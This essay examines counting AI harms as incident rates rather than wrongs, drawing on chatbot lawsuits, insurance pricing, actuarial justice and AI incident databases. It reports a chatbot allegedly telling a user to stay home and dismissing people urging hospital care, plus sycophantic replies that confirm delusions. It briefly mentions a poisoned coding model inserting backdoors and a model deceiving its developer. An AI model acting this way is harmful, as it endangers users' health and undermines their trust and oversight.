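# Treating AI harm as an incident rate: effects on accountability, deterrence and safety culture

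## What does it mean to treat AI harm as a rate instead of a wrong?

When an AI system injures someone, a court treats the injury as an individual wrong that one party did to another and has to answer for, while an insurer or an epidemiologist treats it as one of many similar events to count, cost and make rarer. The second approach is the actuarial framing, named after actuaries, who calculate insurance prices. It is much older than AI, since insurance developed around it and parts of criminal justice later adopted it. People now apply both approaches to chatbots. Injured users and bereaved families are suing developers, developers publish estimates of how often their models respond badly, and a young insurance market is trying to price the losses.

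### One harm, two descriptions

Dangerous medical advice is one kind of AI harm. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Quartz's (2026) summary of the complaint, Winters had spent months asking ChatGPT about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. ChatGPT allegedly told him to stay at home and rest in a recliner, and to see a professional only after eight to ten more episodes. Winters ended up in intensive care with a massive pulmonary embolism (blood clots blocking the arteries of the lungs). According to the complaint, a doctor who treated him attributed the clots partly to the long inactivity.

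Treating this harm as a wrong means asking who did it, whether they were at fault and what they owe. Winters's lawyers blame OpenAI and Altman. Tech Justice Law, one of the groups behind the suit, says in its statement *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* that they put engagement and profit ahead of safety and left out guardrails that could have protected him. Winters wants money for what he lost, including his post as a pastor. He also wants the court to suspend ChatGPT Health, a service for medical questions, until independent evaluators have reviewed it. He further argues that the chatbot was practising medicine without a license, CBS News reported in *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

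OpenAI's spokesperson replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that the terms of service address this, which disputes the company's duty. The spokesperson added that more recent models are better at spotting when a user needs professional care. This second reply treats the harm as a rate. It concerns how often the failure happens now and has little bearing on what OpenAI owes Winters for 2025.

Treating the same harm as a rate means asking how often it happens, how much damage it does and what would make it less frequent. To measure frequency, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health on 60 patient scenarios they had written. Digital Health reported in *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* that the tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of the true emergencies. It did well on strokes and severe allergic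 reactions but badly where the danger was less obvious. An engineer can use these results, but the 52% is a share of invented emergencies and doesn't measure how many real users come to harm.

OpenAI has applied the same approach to mental health. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company described a cycle of defining the problem, measuring it, checking the definitions with outside experts, changing the model and measuring again. It estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental-health conversations by 65%. The post does not mention anyone who was injured or at fault.

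### The terms

The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and exposure is the amount of activity that could produce one. The unit of exposure depends on the trade. In their textbook on setting insurance prices, Werner and Modlin count one house insured for one year as one exposure. For a chatbot the unit might be a conversation, so five injuries in ten million conversations would make a rate of one in two million. A careless choice of unit can mislead, because the rate changes with the unit. OpenAI's figure, for example, is 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages.

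Insurers estimate losses using frequency, how often losses occur, and severity, how large each one is. In Werner and Modlin's example, two million insured units produce 100,000 claims, a frequency of 5%. The claims total $300 million, so the average severity is $3,000. Multiplying frequency by severity gives an expected loss of $150 per unit, and the insurer adds expenses and profit to set the premium. Insurers usually measure frequency by counting claims, so the figure omits incidents in which someone is injured but nobody files a claim.

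Tail risk is the risk of rare losses far larger than the typical one. Gen Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), gives the example of an imaginary portfolio of 10,000 cyber policies. In an ordinary year, 2% of policyholders suffer a contained incident costing $250,000 on average, for an expected loss of $50 million. In the rare case, 4,000 policyholders write software with the same AI coding assistant, and someone poisons the underlying model so that it recommends code with a hidden backdoor. If every affected policy paid its $2 million limit, the losses would total $8 billion, 160 times the expected loss in an ordinary year. Gen Re declines to put a probability on this maximum because no insurer has a record of such an event.

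Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to those affected or to an authority, and bearing consequences for it. A court would hold OpenAI accountable if it required the company to justify the advice Winters received, and to pay if the justification failed.

Deterrence is the effect of expected penalties or costs on how much care someone takes: an employer who pays for every crushed hand has a reason to buy machine guards. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives workers' compensation in the United States as a success of this kind. Once the law had clearly made employers liable in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. (Trout works for a start-up that insures AI, and a fall over two decades of changing technology surely had more than one cause.)

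Safety culture is an organisation's shared habits of noticing, reporting and acting on danger. Trout also gives an example where these habits are missing. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by the insurer have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This lowers the company's legal risk, but its staff do not learn how the attackers got in.

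### A better rate and more victims

Suppose a chatbot service holds 100 million conversations a week, one conversation in a million ends with an injured user, and each injury costs $200,000. Later, use triples and the engineers halve the injury rate.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a week | 100 million | 300 million |
| Injuries per million conversations | 1 | 0.5 |
| People injured a week | 100 | 150 |
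| Total cost a week | $20 million | $30 million |
| Expected loss per conversation | 20 cents | 10 cents |

The number of people injured is the rate multiplied by the amount of use, so it falls only if the rate falls by a larger factor than use grows. Because use tripled, the engineers would have had to cut the rate to a third of its old level just to keep the number of people injured from rising. They halved it, which is a real achievement, but 50 more people are injured each week than before.

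The table doesn't show whether the world is worse off, because that depends on what the extra 200 million conversations replaced. The service may be preventing more injuries than it adds if those users would otherwise have followed worse advice from a web forum, but it is probably adding more than it prevents if they would have phoned a nurse.

The rate of harm can fall while the total rises, and this seems to have happened with chatbots and self-harm. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimated that users in the United States turned to a chatbot for support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of those conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the share fell from 60%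 to about a third even though the number rose. They label this pattern "mitigating". After allowing for uncertainty, they give that label a weight of 59%, against 10% for the alternative that the rate was rising too, and assign the rest to "unclassifiable".

The estimated totals are shaky. Mengesha and colleagues scaled OpenAI's figures up to the whole industry, and they took the share of bad replies from OpenAI's results on deliberately difficult conversations. OpenAI warns that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary traffic, so the true totals are probably lower. They also counted bad replies, many of which may have injured nobody. The direction of change is easier to believe, though they assume that other companies' chatbots improved in step with ChatGPT.

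### What each description is good for

Some harms are visible only in bulk. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated classifiers on 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic. In 0.076% of them they found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. That looks tiny, but at 100 million conversations a day it comes to 76,000 daily. Taking moderate and severe cases of all the kinds of distortion they studied, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% in software development, a difference that nobody could have read off a single transcript. They also found that users gave the problematic conversations more approval than average. People who are pleased with an answer seldom complain about it, let alone sue, so a system that waits for complaints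 would miss most of this. (The classifiers measured potential for harm. Signs that a user had actually come away with a distorted view were rarer, at 0.048%.)

Small harms can also add up to a large one. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. Each image might score 2 or 3 for severity, while the pattern across millions of them scores 4 or 5. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together.

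Rates also allow comparison between products. Clinicians working with OpenAI judged that its newer model, GPT-5, gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o in difficult mental-health conversations. Lawsuits cannot supply that kind of information. In October 2026, *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reported another suit against OpenAI, from the family of a woman with epilepsy. Together with Winters's suit, it is a reason to look for a pattern, but two suits don't show how common such advice is or whether a rival chatbot is safer.

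An individual case can expose a cause that nobody thought to measure. When Winters mentioned that church members were urging him to go to hospital, the AI allegedly replied that most people, including well-meaning church members, did not understand his home recovery. If that is accurate, the advice was wrong and also undercut the people most likely to correct it. A test that scores answers to 60 written scenarios would probably miss this, because finding it required reading months of conversation.

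A victim's claim is also decided in the individual case, and a rate alone cannot decide it. The *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), part of a manual on scientific evidence, distinguishes general causation (whether an exposure can cause a disease) from specific causation (whether it caused the disease in a particular person). Epidemiology deals with general causation. Sanders, Faigman and colleagues explain that a plaintiff must also prove specific causation by showing that the exposure more likely than not caused the plaintiff's injury. Suppose heavy users of a health chatbot suffered 12 blood clots for every 10 among otherwise identical people who never used it. The chatbot would account for two of every 12 clots, but the figures would not identify which two. To decide whether it caused a particular patient's clot, a court would need that patient's transcripts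 and medical records.

The same harm can be counted in a rate and treated as a wrong. A hospital can track its infection rate and still answer to each patient it infected. The difficulty starts when companies decide what to fix, insurers decide what to charge and regulators decide what to permit mostly by looking at the rate.

### Describing, pricing and accepting

People who object to treating harm as a rate and people who defend it often have different activities in mind. One is describing harm, which means estimating how often it happens and to whom. This is factual work and commits nobody to anything. It can even help a victim, because a company that has published its model's failure rate will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a failure.

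Pricing harm means attaching money to it and making someone pay. A price doesn't imply approval, since insurers price house fires without believing that any number of them is fine. But pricing requires choosing what to count. A liability insurer counts roughly what claimants can recover, so unclaimed injuries have a price of zero. It also matters whether the price is measured per conversation or in total. In the invented case, the expected loss per conversation halves, which looks like progress, but the weekly bill rises from $20 million to $30 million and the number of victims rises too. Trout argues that even crude premiums are useful because they rise with the amount of activity, so a company pays more as it grows, whether or not the insurer can judge how careful it is.

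Accepting harm means deciding how much of it is tolerable. Social media platforms faced this decision some years before chatbot developers did. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, describes how platforms moved from judging each post on its own towards balancing interests across the whole system. Douek argues that some mistakes are certain at that scale, so the relevant questions are "what error rates are reasonable" and which kinds of error to prefer. For example, when Facebook banned advertisements for medical masks in March 2020, its automated systems hampered volunteers who were sewing masks for hospitals and still let some scammers through. Because most of these trade-offs have no right answer, Douek wants platforms to be much more open about their error rates and their reasoning. The argument applies only partly to chatbots, because a platform can restore a post it removed by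 mistake but a patient's death can't be reversed.

Suppose one regulator tolerates one injury per million conversations and another tolerates 120 injured people a week. The first would allow the invented service both before and after its growth, while the second would allow it before and stop it after. They have the same table but disagree about whether to look at the risk each user runs or the number of people who get hurt, and better data would not resolve that disagreement.

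Companies often decide what failure rate to accept without announcing it. In a 2025 post, OpenAI reported that its updated model behaved as desired in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. It did not say what figure would have led it to withdraw the model. A company that keeps a product on the market while knowing roughly how often it fails has accepted that rate for the time being, on behalf of users who mostly do not know it.

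## How did insurance and criminal justice come to govern by statistics?

Employers in nineteenth-century France also accepted a rate of harm on other people's behalf. Their machines injured workers every year, and many of the injured received little or no compensation. In *The Birth of Solidarity*, a history of the French welfare state first published in 1986, the philosopher François Ewald argues that conflict between workers and employers over these accidents turned commercial insurance into an instrument of the state. American courts and prisons adopted a similar way of thinking in the second half of the twentieth century. One of the two scholars who named it had learned to recognise it in a class on accident law.

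### From fault to risk in French factories

The Civil Code of 1804 treated an injury as an individual wrong. *Une épistémologie du droit* (Morissette, 1987), a review of Ewald's book, explains that people had to pay for harm caused by their own faults but could not make others share their bad luck, and that a sensible person saved for misfortune. A worker who lost a hand in a press therefore had to show that the employer had done something wrong. Often the employer had not, because the press was an ordinary one, the worker had looked away for a second, and the injury resulted from industrial work in general rather than from anyone's fault.

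Meanwhile, mathematicians had worked out how to calculate probabilities, and the Belgian Adolphe Quetelet applied their methods to society. Events that look like accidents or free choices individually occur at regular rates in large populations. When about the same number of workers in an industry have their hands crushed every year, the injuries are a regular cost of that industry rather than isolated misfortunes, and somebody has to bear it. The jurists Saleilles and Josserand thought it unjust that the workers, who did not share in the profits, always bore this cost. They wanted whoever profited from a risk to pay for it.

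The French parliament argued for 18 years before it passed the workplace accident law of 1898. Injured workers gained a payment they could count on. They no longer had to prove fault, and ordinary carelessness of their own did not disqualify them. In exchange they gave up the usual civil lawsuit against the employer, in which a worker with good proof might have recovered the whole loss. The new payments were deliberately partial: a worker who was off work for a time got half pay. Workers also gave up something that had no price, because a court that awards a fixed sum for an accident has no need to find that the employer did wrong. (The law kept an exception for "inexcusable" fault, which could raise or lower the payment.)

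Morissette explains that the word "responsible" once referred to the person at fault but came to mean whoever bears the loss. An employer could then be responsible for a crushed hand without anyone suggesting that it had behaved badly.

In Ewald's view, the new law replaced one set of fictions with another. The old law assumed, for example, that a labourer and a factory owner bargained as equals, while the new law relied on ideas such as "risk" and "society". This is a caution against treating the rate as the real harm and the lawsuit as only a story about it. Ewald's claim of a clean break is harder to accept. Morissette objects that it makes each period too uniform, and courts still decide cases about fault. But the insurance model did spread. According to *Workplace Accidents as Social Risk*, most countries insured work accidents before they insured old age, sickness or unemployment, and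 politicians reused the design for the later programmes. Modern no-fault schemes rest on much the same exchange.

By the 1990s, Ewald was defending insurance on moral grounds. Behrent (2019), in *Introduction to François Ewald's "The Values of Insurance"*, calls the 1998 essay triumphalist. Moralists had once suspected insurance of encouraging recklessness, and Ewald answered that it promotes personal responsibility and makes for a "terribly virtuous society".

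### Groups with nothing in common

In *The Ideological Effects of Actuarial Practices* (1988), the American legal scholar Jonathan Simon argued that insurance pricing, standardised testing and similar practices were draining public life of its moral and political meaning.

The argument starts from Foucault's account of discipline in factories, schools and prisons. A disciplinary foreman watches a slow worker, drills and punishes him until he keeps up with the rest. An actuarial manager records how fast everybody works and arranges shifts and pay around the differences. Simon describes this as managing people "in place". A car insurer does this when it charges a bad driver more without trying to change how he drives. Changing people is difficult and expensive, so institutions usually prefer to plan around their failings when they can.

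Simon also thought that this kind of power provokes less resistance. Older classifications described a kind of person. Nineteenth-century doctors and legislators defined the homosexual as a type to control and correct, and the people in that category later used it to organise against them. Members of a statistical class have much less to organise around. In the 1920s criminologists wrote about the "habitual offender", a recognisable type of person with a drinking or gambling problem. By the 1980s they were identifying "high-rate offenders" from combinations of variables, such as an arrest before the age of sixteen and two years out of work.

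Simon calls such groups aggregates. He compares them to the plaintiffs in a class action who have nothing in common except having traded the same manipulated stock, and who tend to be controlled by their lawyers. He calls the process "de-moralization", because the ties and differences between people lose their moral weight.

His main example is a pension case, *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart*. The department made its female employees pay more into the pension plan than men because women live longer on average. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled this illegal sex discrimination. Justice Stevens accepted that the generalisation about women was true, but held that an employer may not apply it to an individual woman whom it doesn't fit.

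Defenders of insurance were appalled. They argued that the plan was fair because it charged each sex what its pensions cost, and a woman's higher payments bought her the same protection against outliving her savings. Simon replies that nobody knows how long a given employee will live, so every plan spreads the cost over some group, and somebody has to choose the group. The department could have charged blondes or right-handed people more, or spread the cost over the whole workforce. He asks why women should bear it when they couldn't change their average lifespan and any one of them might die young.

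Simon is also dissatisfied with the Court's reasoning. Affirmative action is hard to justify under a law concerned only with individuals, and such a law is little help with road accidents or air pollution, where the harm can seldom be traced to one person's choice. He prefers to defend the result on the ground that the pension table treated sex as a neutral technical fact just when feminists were trying to make it a political one.

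Simon admits that no imaginable regression could prove his argument, and he appeals instead to readers' own unease at being sorted. *Manhart* is also an awkward example for him, since the women recognised a common cause, went to court and won. The most likely explanation is that women were already a political group before actuaries classified them. His argument is stronger for categories that exist only in actuarial tables.

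### Petty crime as a fender-bender

In *Reflexiones sobre los orígenes de la justicia actuarial*, Feeley recalls spending early mornings in Guido Calabresi's accident law class at Yale in the autumn of 1972, and the rest of the day in New Haven's lower criminal courts. Calabresi had recently published *The Costs of Accidents*. Feeley took from it that finding out who was at fault often costs more than the accident did, so a sensible system would skip the question and manage accidents cheaply. (Calabresi did care about deterrence, but wanted to achieve it mainly through the price of dangerous activities.) Feeley noticed that court officials were already treating minor offences in a similar way, as events to process. The size of the fines also fitted the comparison with accidents. A typical fine was $50 or $100, while a driver's insurance premium could rise by two or three times that amount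 after a collision and stay up for three to five years.

Malcolm Feeley and Jonathan Simon put their ideas together in *The New Penology* (1992) and in a 1994 chapter called "Actuarial Justice". They argued that people who ran the penal system were losing interest in two old questions, whether an offender was guilty and whether he could reform. The new questions were which risk group he belonged to and how cheaply the system could hold or watch that group. Slingeneyer (2007), in *The new penology*, explains that on this view crime is a normal risk, like illness or unemployment, and the aim is to keep it at a tolerable level. Simon once told an audience of California prison officials that they were becoming like air traffic controllers, who see planes come and go and don't care where they are headed. Feeley retold the story in an interview with Zysman and Sicardi (2019), in *¿Una justicia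 actuarial?*

The measure of success changed too. A parolee's return to prison is a failure if parole is meant to reform people, but it can count as evidence of close supervision if parole is meant to control them. An agency can therefore improve its reported performance by changing what it counts as success. Feeley and Simon concluded that this approach had become "an applied branch of systems theory" rather than criminology.

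Feeley's best evidence is the history of bail. In the early 1960s a New York social worker, Herbert Sturz, found young people in jail on minor charges because they couldn't raise $500. His volunteers looked for defendants with ties to the community, such as a lease, a phone bill or a steady job, and recommended releasing them without bail. The law professor Caleb Foote wanted the courts to build up a constitutional right to bail instead, but few people listened, because prediction was modern, practical and popular with foundations. Dozens of cities set up agencies to predict who would turn up for trial. The politics then changed, and in 1984 Congress allowed federal courts to detain people before trial as dangerous. The agencies started predicting who was dangerous, and were soon also running drug tests and electronic monitoring for people who had not been convicted.

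Liberal reformers built this scoring system to get people released, but it was easier to turn into a tool for detention than a right to bail would have been.

### Did prisons and courts really change?

Some critics object that the new penology was not new. The sociologist Ernest Burgess drew up statistical tables for parole boards in the 1920s, and Bernard Harcourt (2003), another legal scholar, has traced American criminal law's long shift from individualised punishment to prediction. Simon replies that Burgess still sorted people into recognisable types, while the later tables replaced those types with variables. The distinction is important to Simon's theory of identity, but it can't have made much difference to a prisoner whose release depended on the score.

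A more damaging complaint is that the United States was by then punishing people on a huge scale and justifying it in openly moral language. The prison population had quadrupled in the twenty years before the 1992 article, and it kept growing. Feeley told Zysman and Sicardi that this growth came mostly from people who argued that offenders deserved to be locked up. Feeley and Simon had expected much from selective incapacitation, a proposal to reserve long sentences for the few offenders whom statistics identified as most active. Its advocates thought it might even reduce the prison population. Many states instead passed "three strikes" laws, which Simon describes as not actuarial at all, because they let prosecutors decide who was dangerous without any evidence. Simon counts their expectations for selective incapacitation among their biggest errors. In parole, too, California has an elaborate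 risk score for every prisoner, yet according to Simon the officials who release people serving life sentences rely more on whether the prisoner shows remorse and understands why they committed the crime.

According to Slingeneyer, Feeley and Simon had conceded by 2003 that the new penology had not produced an account of crime that the public, the media or politicians would accept. Experts talked about systems and risk, while everyone else still talked about evil and deserved punishment.

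Feeley defends the thesis by arguing that officials switch between the two languages without noticing. He also separates a strong version of actuarial justice, in which agencies make accurate predictions, from a weak version, in which the ambition to predict creates new institutions with new powers. He thinks the strong version largely failed while the weak version flourished. By 2003, 337 jurisdictions had pretrial programmes, but few of them had a valid instrument for assessing risk. This is a fair reply, though it makes the thesis rather hard to refute, since some official will always be talking about risk. The thesis gets its content from the bail agencies, which are a concrete example of the new institutions he describes.

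In *Against Prediction* (2007), Harcourt argues more broadly that even accurate predictions can do damage. Suppose police move patrols from one group to another that offends more often. Offences fall by 100 in the second group but rise by 150 in the first, where people are now less likely to be arrested. Total crime rises by 50, although the police correctly identified the group that offends more. Whether this happens depends on how strongly each group responds to policing, which researchers seldom know.

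Harcourt's second argument assumes less than his first. If two neighbourhoods are the same size and the same share of drivers carry drugs in each, police who search twice as many drivers in one will find about twice as many offenders there. A model trained on those arrests will then recommend sending police back to that neighbourhood. Harcourt proposes that police choose some of their targets at random. Simon finds parts of Harcourt's book too close to Chicago economics, but has returned to the idea of randomising.

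Feeley also describes a failure he saw in New York. More sophisticated bail models required more facts about each defendant, which were often missing. When they were missing, the agency made no recommendation, judges took that as advice against release, and more people stayed in jail. He regards today's sentencing and bail algorithms as actuarial justice with a more appealing name and all the same problems.

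### From prisoners to products

Actuarial justice classifies people, most of whom have little power, by how dangerous officials expect them to be. An AI incident rate describes a product, and the company that makes it can hire good lawyers and choose which figures to publish. Arguments that depend on the powerlessness of the people being classified therefore need to be re-examined before they are applied to AI.

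Justice Stevens's objection doesn't apply to AI systems. A woman who may die at 70 has a grievance when her employer charges her as if she will live to 85, but nobody owes a version of ChatGPT individual consideration. A careful developer might have a financial complaint if its premium is based on a careless industry's record.

The idea of managing in place also mostly fails for AI models. Simon argued that people are expensive to change. A model is cheaper to change, at least per user, because one update reaches everybody, as OpenAI's did for mental-health conversations. But some faults are hard to fix, and a company may then find it cheaper to warn users and insure against the losses. Slingeneyer describes a "prudential" side to the new penology, in which the authorities hand part of the work of managing crime to individuals and communities. When OpenAI answers Scott Winters's lawsuit by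 pointing to terms of service that deal with medical advice, it similarly hands part of the medical risk to the patient.

The loss of moral language has carried over to AI, but mainly inside the companies. OpenAI writes of "undesired" responses, while Winters's lawyers accuse it of putting profit first, language as moral as that of speeches for three-strikes laws. If penal policy is a guide, the experts' vocabulary will exist alongside the public's rather than replace it.

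The claim about success applies best to AI. A developer that decides what counts as a desired reply, builds the test and reports a score of 91% is like a parole agency that defines its own success. Outsiders can't test parole themselves, but anyone with an account can test a chatbot, as the researchers at Mount Sinai did with ChatGPT Health. Outsiders still can't see how often real users are harmed, because the company holds the conversations.

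Simon's aggregates were the people whom institutions sorted, whereas with AI they are the people who get hurt. The users whose conversations with Claude risked distorting their view of reality have no way of finding one another, and many were pleased with the answers and may see no reason to try. Deaths and hospital admissions are easier to notice, and lawyers and advocacy groups can connect the cases. Simon's worry therefore applies mostly to harms that are small or that the victim hasn't recognised. He also leaves little room for a rate to start a political fight, although the regularity of factory accidents helped the French reformers make their case.

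The original argument applies almost unchanged when a company uses statistics to judge individual users. OpenAI already estimates how many of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a company scored each user for such signs, and restricted what high scorers could ask or reported them to someone, it would be predicting danger from people who had little power to object. Feeley's and Harcourt's warnings about missing facts and skewed records would then apply directly.

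The French factory is a closer precedent for AI products than the American prison. In both cases, a business runs an activity for profit, and the activity injures a fairly predictable share of people who had no say in how it was set up. French workers gave up their lawsuits in exchange for a guaranteed payment, whereas chatbot users can still sue but have no automatic claim to money, even when their injury falls within the company's published failure rate.

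## Can AI incident records yield a true rate?

A chatbot company's published failure rate covers only its own model, on tests the company chose. Accident statistics for AI in general have to start from public collections of incidents. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. These collections count harm incompletely and don't measure how much AI is used, so their fast-growing totals can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous, though people often quote them as evidence that it is. Driverless cars are the main kind of AI with figures for both harm and use.

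### Three ways to count

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The harm is "alleged" because the database's human editors record what their sources claim without judging whether it is true. To decide whether AI played a part, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. A near harm counts if something outside the system prevented the injury. If a worker cuts the power to a flailing robot, that is an incident, but if the robot detects its own fault and stops, it usually isn't.

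Each event gets one incident number, however many articles describe it, and editors add a later lawsuit or recall to the existing entry. They may treat a coordinated disinformation campaign as a single incident, and may also give one episode within it a separate number. Material without a specific event, such as a security weakness nobody has exploited or a wrong answer nobody relied on, goes into a separate category of "issues". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that a backlog of such material had built up because their definition of an incident was "eventy".

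AIAAIC has a wider scope than the AI Incident Database. Its name stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, so it can include public disputes and software that few people would call AI. According to a comparison in *Why We Need to Know More* (2022), AIAAIC gives the year of an event, while the AI Incident Database gives start and end dates, and this difference makes it harder to match entries or remove duplicates. Both have depended on volunteers. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, noted that such databases relied on reports from the public and irregular donations.

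The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated system. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, where AI led to harm; hazards, where it plausibly could; and unrelated news. Another model compares each new summary with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and determines whether to merge them. The system adds articles to an event for only four days, so it is likely to file later coverage as a new event.

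These methods produce very different totals. The AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1,618 by the end of July 2026, according to Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,660 incidents and hazards in early December, some 2,600 more than in mid-September. Much of the gap comes from what the monitor includes. Its entries for 5 December include a speech about AI risks by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service and an investor's warning about human extinction. Two entries for 4 December cover the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, caused by investors' fears about AI and encryption. The monitor also labels an attempted romance scam in Taiwan as an incident, although bank staff and police stopped it before the victim lost any money. By the OECD's definition, that looks more like a hazard.

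*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus as of July 2025 on what an AI incident is, and adopted a working definition that includes near misses.

The most widely quoted figure comes from Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. It gives 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, with both counts taken from the AI Incident Database. According to a footnote, the database keeps adding incidents to earlier years, so its current totals may not match the report's. An entry added in summer 2026, for example, concerns a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021.

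### What goes into a count

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × incident rate × share of incidents recorded

Suppose AI systems injure 1,000 people a year in some country, and people use them equally often each year. In the first year, journalists and editors notice 10% of the injuries, and a database gains 100 entries. In the second year, they notice 20% because more reporters cover AI, and the database gains 200 entries. The number of new entries has doubled, although AI injured as many people as before. If safer models had cut injuries to 700 in the second year, the database would still have gained 140 entries, 40% more than in the first.

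The 55% rise in recorded incidents that Stanford reported from 2024 to 2025 could reflect many combinations of changes in AI use, harm per use and the share of incidents that editors caught. Even if editors caught the same share in both years, the change in harm per use depends on how much AI use grew. If use tripled, harm per use fell by almost half. If use grew by only 20%, harm per use rose by 29%. The database has no information that would show which of these happened.

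Editors probably record only a small share of AI incidents, and that share varies a lot. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents* page, press reports and research papers probably cover only a small fraction of what goes wrong. Atherton and McGregor expect their database to overrepresent rich countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and stories in English. Coverage also depends on what the editors happen to be researching. At least 13 of the 148 entries added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had come across reports of fake videos in its election and worked backwards through the local press to see what a thorough search would find. The search was useful, but it would make Kosovo look unusually prone to AI incidents in a ranking of countries by number of entries.

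Entries also differ enormously in severity. That same batch has separate entries for two crashes in Chicago, in which delivery robots from different companies hit bus shelters. It has a single entry for Discord's automated moderation, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images, and a single entry for a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI targeting system was reportedly involved.

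Weighting incidents by severity would help if people could agree on the weights. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research rated the severity of the same ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pilot was small and some of the reports were incomplete, but most reports in the database are incomplete too. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 entries, concluded that some uncertainty about cause, extent and severity is unavoidable.

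Many failures never become public. A patient who follows bad advice from a chatbot and gets sicker may blame the illness, and the doctor may never ask where the advice came from. Scott Winters's case became public because he survived, had the transcripts and found lawyers.

Discrimination can be invisible even to the people it harms. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs through an AI screening tool that selects 30% of the men and 27% of the women for interviews. If the tool had selected women at the men's rate, 300 more of them would have had interviews, but none of the 7,300 women it rejected can tell whether she would have been one of the 300. Atherton and McGregor's rules treat a statistical disparity without identifiable events as an issue, so this harm would not add to the incident count unless somebody sued or an investigator traced particular decisions.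 Incident records are badly suited to finding this kind of harm because it shows up only as a difference between rates.

The OECD reports in its monitor that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using a share is a useful correction for the growing number of journalists who write about AI. But because the denominator is news, a month with many product launches would make AI look safer.

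A survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey comes closer to a rate, because it asks a defined group a fixed question. Stanford HAI reports that the share of organisations saying they had experienced AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, although the public count rose by 55% in 2025. Among organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The survey depends on what managers notice and admit, and it covers harm inside businesses better than harm to the public. Even so, it shows how much the trend depends on the choice of denominator.

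Atherton and McGregor warn against presenting their counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. They consider the database most useful for showing which events have been documented and how institutions responded, so it suits people who want to know what kinds of things go wrong.

### What companies must report by law

Governments have begun to require incident reports from AI companies, which know more about incidents than journalists do. The three most important laws here are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and for the most powerful general-purpose models. The two state laws cover only developers of frontier models, which are trained with the largest amounts of computing power.

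| Law | What triggers a report | Recipient and deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | National regulator, within 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure | Originally due in August 2026; the EU has moved to postpone the high-risk rules, to December 2027 for most uses |
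| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The same kinds of serious incident | The EU's AI Office, "without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | Duty in force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk | State Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
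| New York RAISE Act | Largely the same events as in California, after amendments | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |

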